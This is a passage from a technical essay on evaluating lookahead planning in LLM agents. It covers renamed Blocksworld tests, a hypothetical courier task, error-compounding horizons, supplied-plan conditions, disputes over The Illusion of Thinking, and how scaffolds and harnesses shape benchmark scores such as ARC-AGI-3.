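FLARE improved on ReAct with all three models, so explicit lookahead still helps models that reason at length. But it beat Reflexion with only one, which weakens the case that an agent needs explicit lookahead. Reflexion can do well here partly because the tasks allow revision. If the first choice could not be undone, feedback would come too late to correct it.

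### Renamed Blocksworld

PlanBench guards against recall with "Mystery" Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of the block puzzle but changes the words. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a similar version that consistently replaces the words with either neutral or deliberately deceptive ones. The new words don't affect a program that searches for plans, since every move still does the same thing, but a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks may do worse.

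Models have improved rapidly on such tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains, both with ordinary names and with random strings in their place. Its Blocksworld puzzles had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and any valid plan counted. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random ones. GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and 231. The best conventional planning program solved 234 either way.

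Renaming doesn't always prevent a model from recognizing a domain. In its reasoning traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because renaming lowered its score by 7 both on the domains it recognized (from 104 to 97) and on those it didn't (from 141 to 134).

A drop in score after renaming doesn't prove recall either, because unfamiliar words also make a puzzle harder to follow. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the older model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles with progressively more of the names replaced. It solved 27 with the ordinary names and 16 with all of them replaced, although the shortest plans had not changed. The extra failures came from badly written moves and moves the rules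 did not allow. Renaming can also require more written reasoning. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery puzzle, so a tight token limit could lower the score by itself.

Even a high score on Mystery Blocksworld is weak evidence of lookahead. Corrêa and colleagues observed that Gemini often used the method described earlier of putting every block on the table first, which needs no lookahead. New names make the solution harder to remember, but they leave the greedy solution intact. None of the three tests follows all six design rules:

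| Design rule | Knowledge graph with traps | DeepPlanning | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading local cue | Yes | Yes, in tasks with coupons | Only if the scorer wants the shortest plan |
| Wrong choice is final or costly | Often | No, until submission | No |
| Subgoals interfere | No, there is one goal | Yes | Yes, but clearing the towers first avoids it |
| All information at the start | Yes | No | Yes |
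| Recall does not help | No | Partly | Partly |
| Depth set separately from length | No | No | No |

### Validate the task before using it

Before giving the task to an agent, the evaluator should confirm that an exact solver succeeds, a greedy solver fails and people can do it.

An exact solver is a program guaranteed to find the best solution given enough time. For the courier task, it can trace all three corridors. It should confirm that exactly one first choice leads to the depot and that the answer key lists that choice. The evaluator can then limit how many moves ahead the solver looks and raise the limit one move at a time. With the wall at move 5, the solver should need to look five moves ahead to find the open corridor. If four is enough, the map reveals the correct choice too early.

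The solver can also be used to find trivial tasks. Debnath and colleagues generated 200 Blocksworld puzzles and solved 126 by exhaustive search within a fixed budget. In 15 of those, the blocks were already in the goal position, so an agent that did nothing would pass. They left out the 74 unsolved puzzles, which probably removed many of the hardest. An evaluator can avoid losing hard puzzles this way by choosing the solution first and building the task around it, for example by picking the open corridor before drawing the map.

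Building a task from a known solution doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. The DeepPlanning team built its tasks this way and had human experts check them, but Qwen still had to revise several shopping tasks and correct some answers in March 2026. GPT-5.2's shopping score rose from 54.2% on the original version to 61.4% on the revised one.

The greedy solver should get the same information as the agent and fail because of the cue the designer planted. In a shopping task, it could pick the cheapest suitable item in each category and then apply any coupon that fits. If it finds the best cart, the coupons haven't made the choices depend on one another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report no result for a solver like this, so it is unclear how many of their tasks require more than good local choices.

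People should attempt the task with the same instructions, information and tools as the agent, including pencil and paper if the agent can write out its reasoning. Someone who can trace a route on a drawn map may not find it when the map is given as a list of 60 connected squares. If people fail for that reason, the test is measuring how well an agent reads an awkward format. People's mistakes can also reveal ambiguities in the written rules, which the solver can't reveal because it uses the designer's code.

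### Signs of a leaked shortcut

Some shortcuts only become apparent when an agent takes the test. Several results should make an evaluator suspicious:

- The agent does well without the map. With a blank map it should deliver about 100 parcels in 300 runs, and more than 116 suggests that something else reveals the corridor.
- The score matches a simple rule. If the sign always misleads, about 150 deliveries suggests that the agent has learned to avoid it.
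- The score falls when the evaluator lists the corridors in a different order or rewords their descriptions without changing the routes.
- A simple statistical model can predict the right corridor from surface features, such as the number of bends or the length of its description.
- The score stays the same as the wall moves further away. An agent that traces every corridor perfectly would also produce this result, so the evaluator should check it with the blank map.
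- The reasoning trace names a familiar puzzle or justifies the choice without mentioning the route.

A score well below chance suggests that the agent is consistently following a misleading cue or applying a faulty method, as Xu and colleagues concluded about several models on their deeper star graphs. In the courier task, the evaluator can find out which by checking how often the agent's wrong choices match the sign.

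## Measure execution separately from planning

A courier that fails to deliver gets the same score whether it chose the wrong corridor or chose the right one and made an execution error at a later bend. An evaluator can distinguish these failures by rerunning the task with the right corridor supplied, or by scoring the choice of corridor before the courier moves. Both methods matter more on long tasks, because small execution errors add up quickly.

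### How small errors add up

If one wrong step ruins a task, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t. The horizon H is the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s, so p^H = s. Taking logarithms gives H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
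| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the agent can finish. Halving the error rate again adds only a quarter of a percentage point and doubles the length once more. Progress on short tasks can therefore seem to be slowing down while the horizon keeps growing exponentially. This is the "illusion" in the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues, who derive the formula.

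The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they occur at a constant rate and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents break these assumptions, so their horizons can be longer or shorter than the formula predicts. An agent with 99% accuracy that repairs nine out of ten slips has a horizon of 693 steps instead of 69. If its mistakes lead to further mistakes instead, its horizon is shorter than 69 steps.

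Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never errs on half of the tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95%, which would give 8% success at 50 steps if every task had that accuracy. The agent would instead succeed about 50% of the time, almost entirely on the easy half. An evaluator can check for such problems by measuring the horizon at two success levels, because the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon if the assumptions hold.

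### What longer task horizons show

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete. It measures length in human working time rather than steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) found the same doubling time after revising its tasks in January. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

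Better execution alone could produce growth like this, even if models got no better at choosing what to do. Suppose that an hour of human work consists of 60 steps and that the formula's assumptions hold. A model with a one-hour horizon then makes an error about once in 87 steps, and one with a 27-hour horizon about once in 2,340.

Better planning could also lengthen the horizon. Suppose a task opens with one decision, which the agent gets right 75% of the time, followed by steps that it gets right 99% of the time. The agent's 50% horizon is 40 steps. It could reach 69 steps by always making the right decision, or by raising its accuracy on the later steps to 99.4% without deciding any better. Because the horizon is the same in both cases, we can't tell from it whether planning or execution improved.

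The horizons are also imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times were guesses.

METR's November update includes some work that depends more on judgment than easily checked tasks do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. This suggests gains on checkable tasks don't fully carry over to deciding what is worth doing, although designing an evaluation also takes knowledge and taste.

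A fall in success on longer tasks is just as hard to interpret. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes. Errors may have accumulated over the extra steps, but the longer tasks also involve coordinating more applications, which may take more planning.

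### Supply the plan and measure what still goes wrong

In a supplied-plan condition, the evaluator tells the agent the right plan, so any remaining failures are in execution. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the plan is always supplied. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" is 40 and "cloud" is −15, the total after both words is 25. The model only has to carry out these steps, because the words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge.

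The researchers first tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without written reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first addition right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would give that result, but the model started close to 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen later.

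Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To find out which, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse these models did. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

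Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the answer right rather than to continue the text plausibly. Another is that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the history, so they worked out each turn afresh. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals was less effective, because the checking used up space in the prompt and introduced new arithmetic mistakes.

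Self-conditioning also seems to affect agents on more realistic tasks. The researchers read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because judging whether a step in such a task was correct is often subjective.

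In another experiment, the model received all the words at once and had to give the final total. The researchers looked for the longest list that it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words. With it, they managed far more:

| Model (2025) | Longest list at 80% success | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,750 steps |
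| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

The error rates in the last column come from the formula, so they are accurate only if its assumptions hold. The scores are more than a year old, and the best models of late 2026 can probably go further. The method should remain useful, since an evaluator can generate a new dictionary for every run and no model can have memorized it.

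Good results on the adding task don't guarantee good execution elsewhere. The task has only one right total, while an agent in a real environment has many possible actions and may depart from a supplied plan because it has found another that works just as well.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A supplied plan also helps to explain a much-discussed result. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested early-2025 reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning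 problems.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the number of moves measures the amount of execution, not the difficulty of the problem. The Tower of Hanoi, as described earlier, needs no lookahead. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. An agent whose accuracy stays at 99% per move would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine.

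The comment also reports a preliminary test in which models wrote a program to solve the puzzle instead of listing the moves. They were highly accurate on the 15-disk version, which takes 32,767 moves to solve. This shows that they knew the method, but the program is a common textbook exercise, so they may have recalled it.

Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the models must have the right plan, because they follow it for many moves before going wrong, and that they eventually fail at executing it.

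In the original study, Shojaee and colleagues tested something similar by putting the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of counters. The models failed at about the same puzzle size as they had without the method. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence of a deeper weakness, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But we would expect the same result if finding the method had never been the obstacle. The two sides largely agree that the models can't reliably carry out a long procedure, which is not a failure of planning by the definition given earlier. They disagree about whether to call it a failure of reasoning.

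In a revised version of the paper, the researchers answer several other criticisms. They show that the models fail well before they run out of space, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. This is evidence against a space limit but not against execution errors, because an agent with a constant error rate makes its first mistake after the same average number of moves however long the puzzle is. The researchers also made one model, DeepSeek-R1, always choose its most likely next token, and its performance still collapsed. This rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but not execution errors, since the most likely token can still be wrong.

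Some of their results are harder to attribute to a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also failed at River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 crossings, and the model usually broke a rule after about four. Length can't be the reason, because the same model was almost perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves.

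*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the original River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The revised paper keeps only those with fewer than six pairs, but the failures at three pairs remain. These failures could come from poor lookahead, trouble keeping track of the rules or, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest, a lack of examples in the training data. The researchers did not supply a solution method for this puzzle, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

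### Calculate the courier's two success rates

In the courier task, the evaluator supplies the plan by adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "take the left corridor". The sentence should contain only the decision. If it listed all 20 moves, the courier would just have to copy them, and the test would no longer measure how well the courier follows a corridor on its own.

Suppose an old and a new model each make 300 runs with the sentence and 300 without. The sign is right in a random third of the runs, so a courier who doesn't look ahead chooses correctly one time in three.

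| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries when the courier chooses | 180 (60%) | 216 (72%) |
| Deliveries when told the corridor | 240 (80%) | 288 (96%) |
| Estimated right choices | 75% | 75% |
| Right choices after correcting for guessing | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on each later move | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The delivery rate is the rate of right choices times the rate of successful execution. The old model delivers in 60% of its runs and executes successfully 80% of the time, so it must have chosen correctly in 0.60/0.80 = 75% of its runs.

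Some of those choices were lucky guesses. If the model works out the route in a share k of the runs and guesses in the rest, with a one-in-three chance of being right, it is right in k + (1 − k)/3 of the runs. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives k = 0.625. This estimate depends on how often the model's guesses are right. If the sign was always misleading and the model had learned to avoid it, its guesses would be right half the time, and k would be 0.5.

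The new model delivers 36 more parcels, but its ratio is also 75% (0.72/0.96), so the whole gain comes from execution. Someone who saw only the scores of 60% and 72% might have concluded that the new model plans better.

With 300 runs in each condition, sampling error is still considerable. The 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points for the old model's 75% and about ±6 for the new model's. A real difference of up to 10 points in how well the models choose could go undetected.

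The ratio can also be wrong if the maps on which it is hard to choose a corridor are also hard to walk. Suppose a courier always chooses and executes correctly on half of the maps, but on the other half it chooses correctly 50% of the time and executes correctly 60% of the time. It delivers 65% of the parcels on its own and 80% when told which corridor to take, so the ratio implies that it chooses correctly 81% of the time, although it actually does so 75% of the time.

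The evaluator should therefore also log which corridor the courier enters. This measures the rate of right choices directly and reduces the margin of error to about 5 points. It also checks the supplied-plan condition. If the log shows 225 right choices and 180 deliveries, the old model executed successfully in 80% of the runs where it chose correctly, which matches its rate when told the corridor. If it shows 255 right choices, the rate was only 71%, and being told the corridor must have helped with more than the choice. For example, the extra sentence might have kept the model from writing a long trace that distracted it later. A placebo plan, which adds text without useful advice, can help test for such effects.

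Many tasks have no single decisive step to log. For these, the evaluator can record a few decisions that determine the outcome, such as which flight an agent books first. If several plans would work, the evaluator should count as correct any choice that still allows a solution.

### Score the plan before the agent acts

The opposite approach is to ask for a plan and score it without carrying it out. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 4,209 cases in 22 domains. In 1,109 of them, the model receives a request and a set of tools and must write a complete plan, including every tool call and the reason for it. In another 900, it sees a partly finished task and proposes the next one to three actions. The remaining cases include irrelevant tools, a broken tool or a request that can't be met. A language model judges whether each plan would work and identifies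 errors, such as a missing prerequisite or a violated constraint.

| Model | Complete plans judged correct | Next actions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |

All 12 models did worse on complete plans than on next actions, and the gap was much wider for the weaker ones. The two sets contain different cases, but the researchers also found a gap when they tested both tasks on the same 300 samples. So a model that usually chooses a sensible next action can still be poor at writing a complete plan. The gap doesn't measure lookahead alone, since a complete plan has more places to go wrong and the model gets no feedback while writing it.

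Irrelevant tools lowered GPT-5's score on complete plans from 77.3% to 55.4%, but its score on next actions fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. Models also struggled to recognize when no plan was possible. When a request lacked necessary information, GPT-5 refused to plan in 40% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 19%.

This approach keeps execution errors out of the score, but it relies on the judge. In the courier task, the evaluator can ask for the name of a corridor and compare the reply with the correct answer. A plan for a research project or a holiday is harder to mark. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extend some of the example solutions that guide the judge. This might favour plans written in a similar style, although that model came only third. The design rules for tasks still apply, since a model may recall a good plan from memory.

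It is also unclear how much higher-scoring plans improve results. Sun and colleagues had three models revise their plans using the benchmark's criteria, then carry them out on 400 tasks from two tests of tool use. Both the plans and the results improved. But *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* found almost no relationship between judged plan quality and success on ALFWorld, where the correlation never exceeded 0.18. One reason may be that the judge's scores barely separated good plans from bad ones, with averages mostly between 2.4 and 2.8 out of 3.

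### Check that the agent follows the plan

Scoring a plan in advance helps predict an agent's behaviour only if the agent then follows the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested this with three models that wrote a plan and then worked through the task in an ordinary loop of reasoning and tool calls. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The paper reports that only 22 to 45% of runs kept the plan's structure on three benchmarks covering household tasks, web browsing and software bugs, though its detailed results include a lower figure of 12% for Gemma-4-26B on the software bugs. On WebArena, another web browsing benchmark, the range was 42 to 68%.

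On the household tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed longer plans less often. It kept to 37% of plans with four or five steps, 10% of those with six or seven, and 1% of those with eight to ten.

These percentages are rough because it is hard to say whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs had an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan can also be sensible, such as when an agent that planned to look for a mug in the cupboard sees one on the table.

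An agent may ignore a supplied plan too, which would distort the courier calculation. Suppose the old model ignores the plan in 40% of runs and chooses for itself. Its scores of 60% and 80% would then mean that it chooses correctly 64% of the time and executes successfully 93% of the time, rather than 75% and 80%. The evaluator should also log the first corridor in the supplied-plan runs and report how often the courier took the planned one.

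A plan may also have less effect as the task goes on. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked Llama-3.1-70B for a plan near the start of household tasks and recorded the network's internal activity before each later action. They then replayed the same actions and observations with the request and the plan removed. The average difference in activity was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, about a quarter as much.

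This doesn't show that the model forgot the plan, because the replayed history still contained actions and reasoning that the plan had shaped. The two versions therefore had more in common with every step. The pattern didn't hold in a smaller test of Qwen3-32B with written reasoning, where the difference grew as the task went on.

Mehta and Datta also tested a scaffold that deletes old messages to save space. Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when it kept only the instructions and the last four messages. When it also kept the plan, it completed 20.7%, so the agent evidently needed other things from its history, such as where it had already looked. The researchers had only the totals for each condition, so they could not calculate margins of error, but the loss from deleting the history is large.

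An evaluator who runs a supplied-plan condition on a long task should therefore keep the full history, or at least treat it identically in both conditions. The courier task avoids most of this problem because its only decision comes at the first move. If there were a second fork at move 15, the evaluator could give the correct turn at the start in some runs and just before the fork in others. A higher score when the turn is given just before the fork would suggest that the courier had lost track of the plan in the other runs, even if it could follow a corridor well.

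## Vary the scaffold and see what the score owes to it

In a supplied-plan run, the evaluator gives the agent a plan on purpose, but a scaffold can also supply one without anyone noticing. To check whether this affects the score, an evaluator can run one model on the same tasks under several scaffolds that do different amounts of the planning. Most published comparisons vary something else, such as the tools, which helps explain why their results disagree.

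### What a scaffold can do for a model

A scaffold may split a task into parts, order the steps, search through options, remember what has happened, retry after a failure and decide when to stop. Each of these functions can help a model carry out its own decisions, or can make the decision being tested in the model's place. The courier task has examples of both.

| Function | Only supports execution | Replaces planning |
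|---|---|---|
| Split the task | Asks for one move at a time after the courier has chosen a corridor | Breaks the choice into steps, such as tracing each corridor back from the depot |
| Order the steps | Opens the map before asking for a move | Sends out first the parcel that has only one usable corridor |
| Search | Finds the courier's position on the map | Runs a route finder and adds its answer to the prompt |
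| Remember | Keeps a list of moves made so far | Keeps the right corridor from an earlier run on the same map |
| Retry | Repeats a move after a network error | Restarts the run after a dead end |
| Decide when to stop | Ends the run after 20 moves | Rejects a wrong corridor before the door locks |

Retries are easy to overlook. If the scaffold restarts the run after each dead end, the courier can try every corridor, so the locked door no longer matters and the courier doesn't need to look ahead.

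Memory is the hardest function to classify. A scaffold that stores the model's own plan and shows it again later does no planning, but it spares the model from working out the plan again. Notes written by the scaffold's designer, however, may contain decisions that the model never made.

A quick test is to replace the model with a rule that can't plan and leave the scaffold running. A rule that follows a misleading sign should deliver no parcels. If it delivers any inside the scaffold, the scaffold is making the choice or correcting it.

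### Return the decisions to the model in stages

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, whose benchmark of trade records a script could nearly solve without a language model, go further and define three levels of scaffold. Their method works as a procedure for other tasks:

1. List every decision that affects the score, and write down whether the scaffold or the model makes it.
2. Keep the tools, the tasks and the scorer the same at every level, and make sure that the scorer checks whether the answer is right.
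3. At level L0, let the scaffold make all the decisions. The model only fills in blanks in a template.
4. At level L1, give the model the one decision that the test is about and leave the clerical work to the scaffold. In the trade benchmark, the model chooses whether to retry or skip after a fault.
5. At level L2, give the model everything, including writing out and submitting the final answer.

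Seven models attempted a task with duplicate records at L0 and L2. At L0, all seven submitted identical files and got perfect scores. At L2, four still got perfect scores, but GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B got zero.

A zero at L2 can mean that a model made bad decisions or that it failed to write the file. Llama-3.3-70B collected about 83% of the records at L1, where the scaffold wrote the file, but submitted an empty file at L2, so its zero doesn't show that it made bad decisions. L1 is meant to separate these causes, but it couldn't in this benchmark because no model chose to skip in any of 120 runs. A decision can only distinguish models if they sometimes choose differently and the choice changes the result. The researchers suggest checking this beforehand with fixed rules, such as one that always retries and one that always skips.

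These decisions concern execution, but the levels apply equally well to planning. The courier task requires choosing a corridor and walking it, and the scaffold can do either. The old and new models from the supplied-plan example both choose the correct corridor 75% of the time. The old model walks a corridor without mistakes 80% of the time, and the new model does so 96% of the time.

| Who chooses | Who walks | Old model's deliveries in 300 runs | New model's deliveries |
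|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Scaffold (L0) | 300 | 300 |
| Scaffold | Model (supplied plan) | 240 | 288 |
| Model | Scaffold (L1) | 225 | 225 |
| Model | Model (L2) | 180 | 216 |

The two models are equal on L1, the level that measures planning, and neither scaffold helped with the choice of corridor. An evaluator who had only the last two rows would still see what looks like a large scaffold effect, because changing the scaffold adds 45 deliveries for the old model and 9 for the new one, which closes the gap between them.

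### Why scaffold comparisons disagree

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects several published cases in which changing the scaffold had a large effect on the score. On SWE-bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real code repositories, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks under a standardized scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models when all of them used SEAL.

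The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also reports large differences between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini, another coding test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-Agent and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold. The same change lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's two scores were nearly 48 percentage points apart.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found small effects on pass rate when it tested two models under three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points. The 8-point gap was a difference of four tasks, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 18 points. Token use differed more, with one scaffold using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

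*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models under three scaffolds on 642 repaired coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the rest was variation between runs.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of units. A share of variance can be tiny when a difference in points is not, because single runs either pass or fail and so vary a great deal by themselves. If evaluators use two scaffolds equally often and the pass rates are p₁ and p₂, with mean p, the scaffold's share is

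((p₁ − p₂)/2)² / (p(1 − p)).

The gap between Claude Opus 4.5's 45.9% and 55.4%, which many people would call large, explains only 0.9% of the variance. Dan and colleagues' 0.3% corresponds to average pass rates of 92.2% under the worst scaffold and 95.2% under the best.

Those pass rates leave little room for a scaffold to help. Kimi K3 solved 96.0 to 97.7% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold, and GLM-5.3 solved 95.6 to 96.6%. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, had the most room to improve and varied the most, from 84.1 to 91.6%.

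The large figures also tend to be the biggest differences among many pairs of scores, as with the swing of "up to" 48 points, and small samples produce big differences by chance. On τ-bench, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, with a single attempt at each. They warn that chance variation was about as large.

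#### Whether the scaffolds differed in planning help

The scaffolds in these studies differed mainly in other ways. SWE-Agent gives a model a special interface for editing code, which the general-purpose scaffold lacks, so a drop from 68% to 34% may only mean that editing became harder. The three scaffolds that Dan and colleagues compared differ in tools and time limits. One offers a single command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, while the other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

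Vats and Golev deliberately kept the planning advice almost constant by giving all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt and the same playbook of skills. One scaffold, OpenHands-SDK, can also delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, which might count as splitting the task. It solved 69% of the tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, while the other two each solved 38%. But those percentages represent only about 11 and 6 runs out of 16, and OpenHands-SDK also has its own retries and checks, so delegation may have had nothing to do with the difference.

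Zhang, Xu and colleagues label eight harness changes by which parts changed. Only three involve scheduling, the part closest to planning, and all three changed other parts too. They attribute the comparison of SEAL with Claude Code to execution, tools and context, so it isn't one of the three.

So we can learn very little from these measurements about how much of a score comes from a scaffold's planning. A large effect may be due to better tools, and a small one may only mean that the scaffolds helped equally with planning, whether a lot or a little.

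Zhang, Xu and colleagues claim more broadly that harnesses often matter more than models when comparable frontier models work on long tasks. They say an experiment could refute this by running each of several models with each of several harnesses and finding more variation between models than between harnesses. Dan and colleagues did find this, but mostly because Inkling was weaker than the other models. Without Inkling, the model averages are less than a point apart, as are the scaffold averages, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

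Scaffolds can also contain answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* excluded a τ-bench scaffold with worked examples in its prompt because data leakage had invalidated its results. Inspecting the agents' logs revealed the leak, and evaluators should inspect logs before concluding that an agent planned.

### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

The best-documented dispute about harnesses concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. In later levels, players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

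For each completed level, the scorer divides a human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result, up to a cap. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%.

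The official harness gave the model no tools and carried only its visible replies forward to later turns. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identified two problems with this harness for GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

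OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Both of those scores come from the 25 public games. The model's official score of 7.8% comes from the 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but official scores never use the public games, so the two models apparently played different games.

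It isn't clear which set is harder. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April paper but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's results under the official harness fit the paper's description.

ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI's models means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for a newer model on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

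| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores under each harness, but the first came from max effort and the second from high. At the same effort, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at max and 45.1 at high. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so a difference of a point or two between effort levels may be chance.

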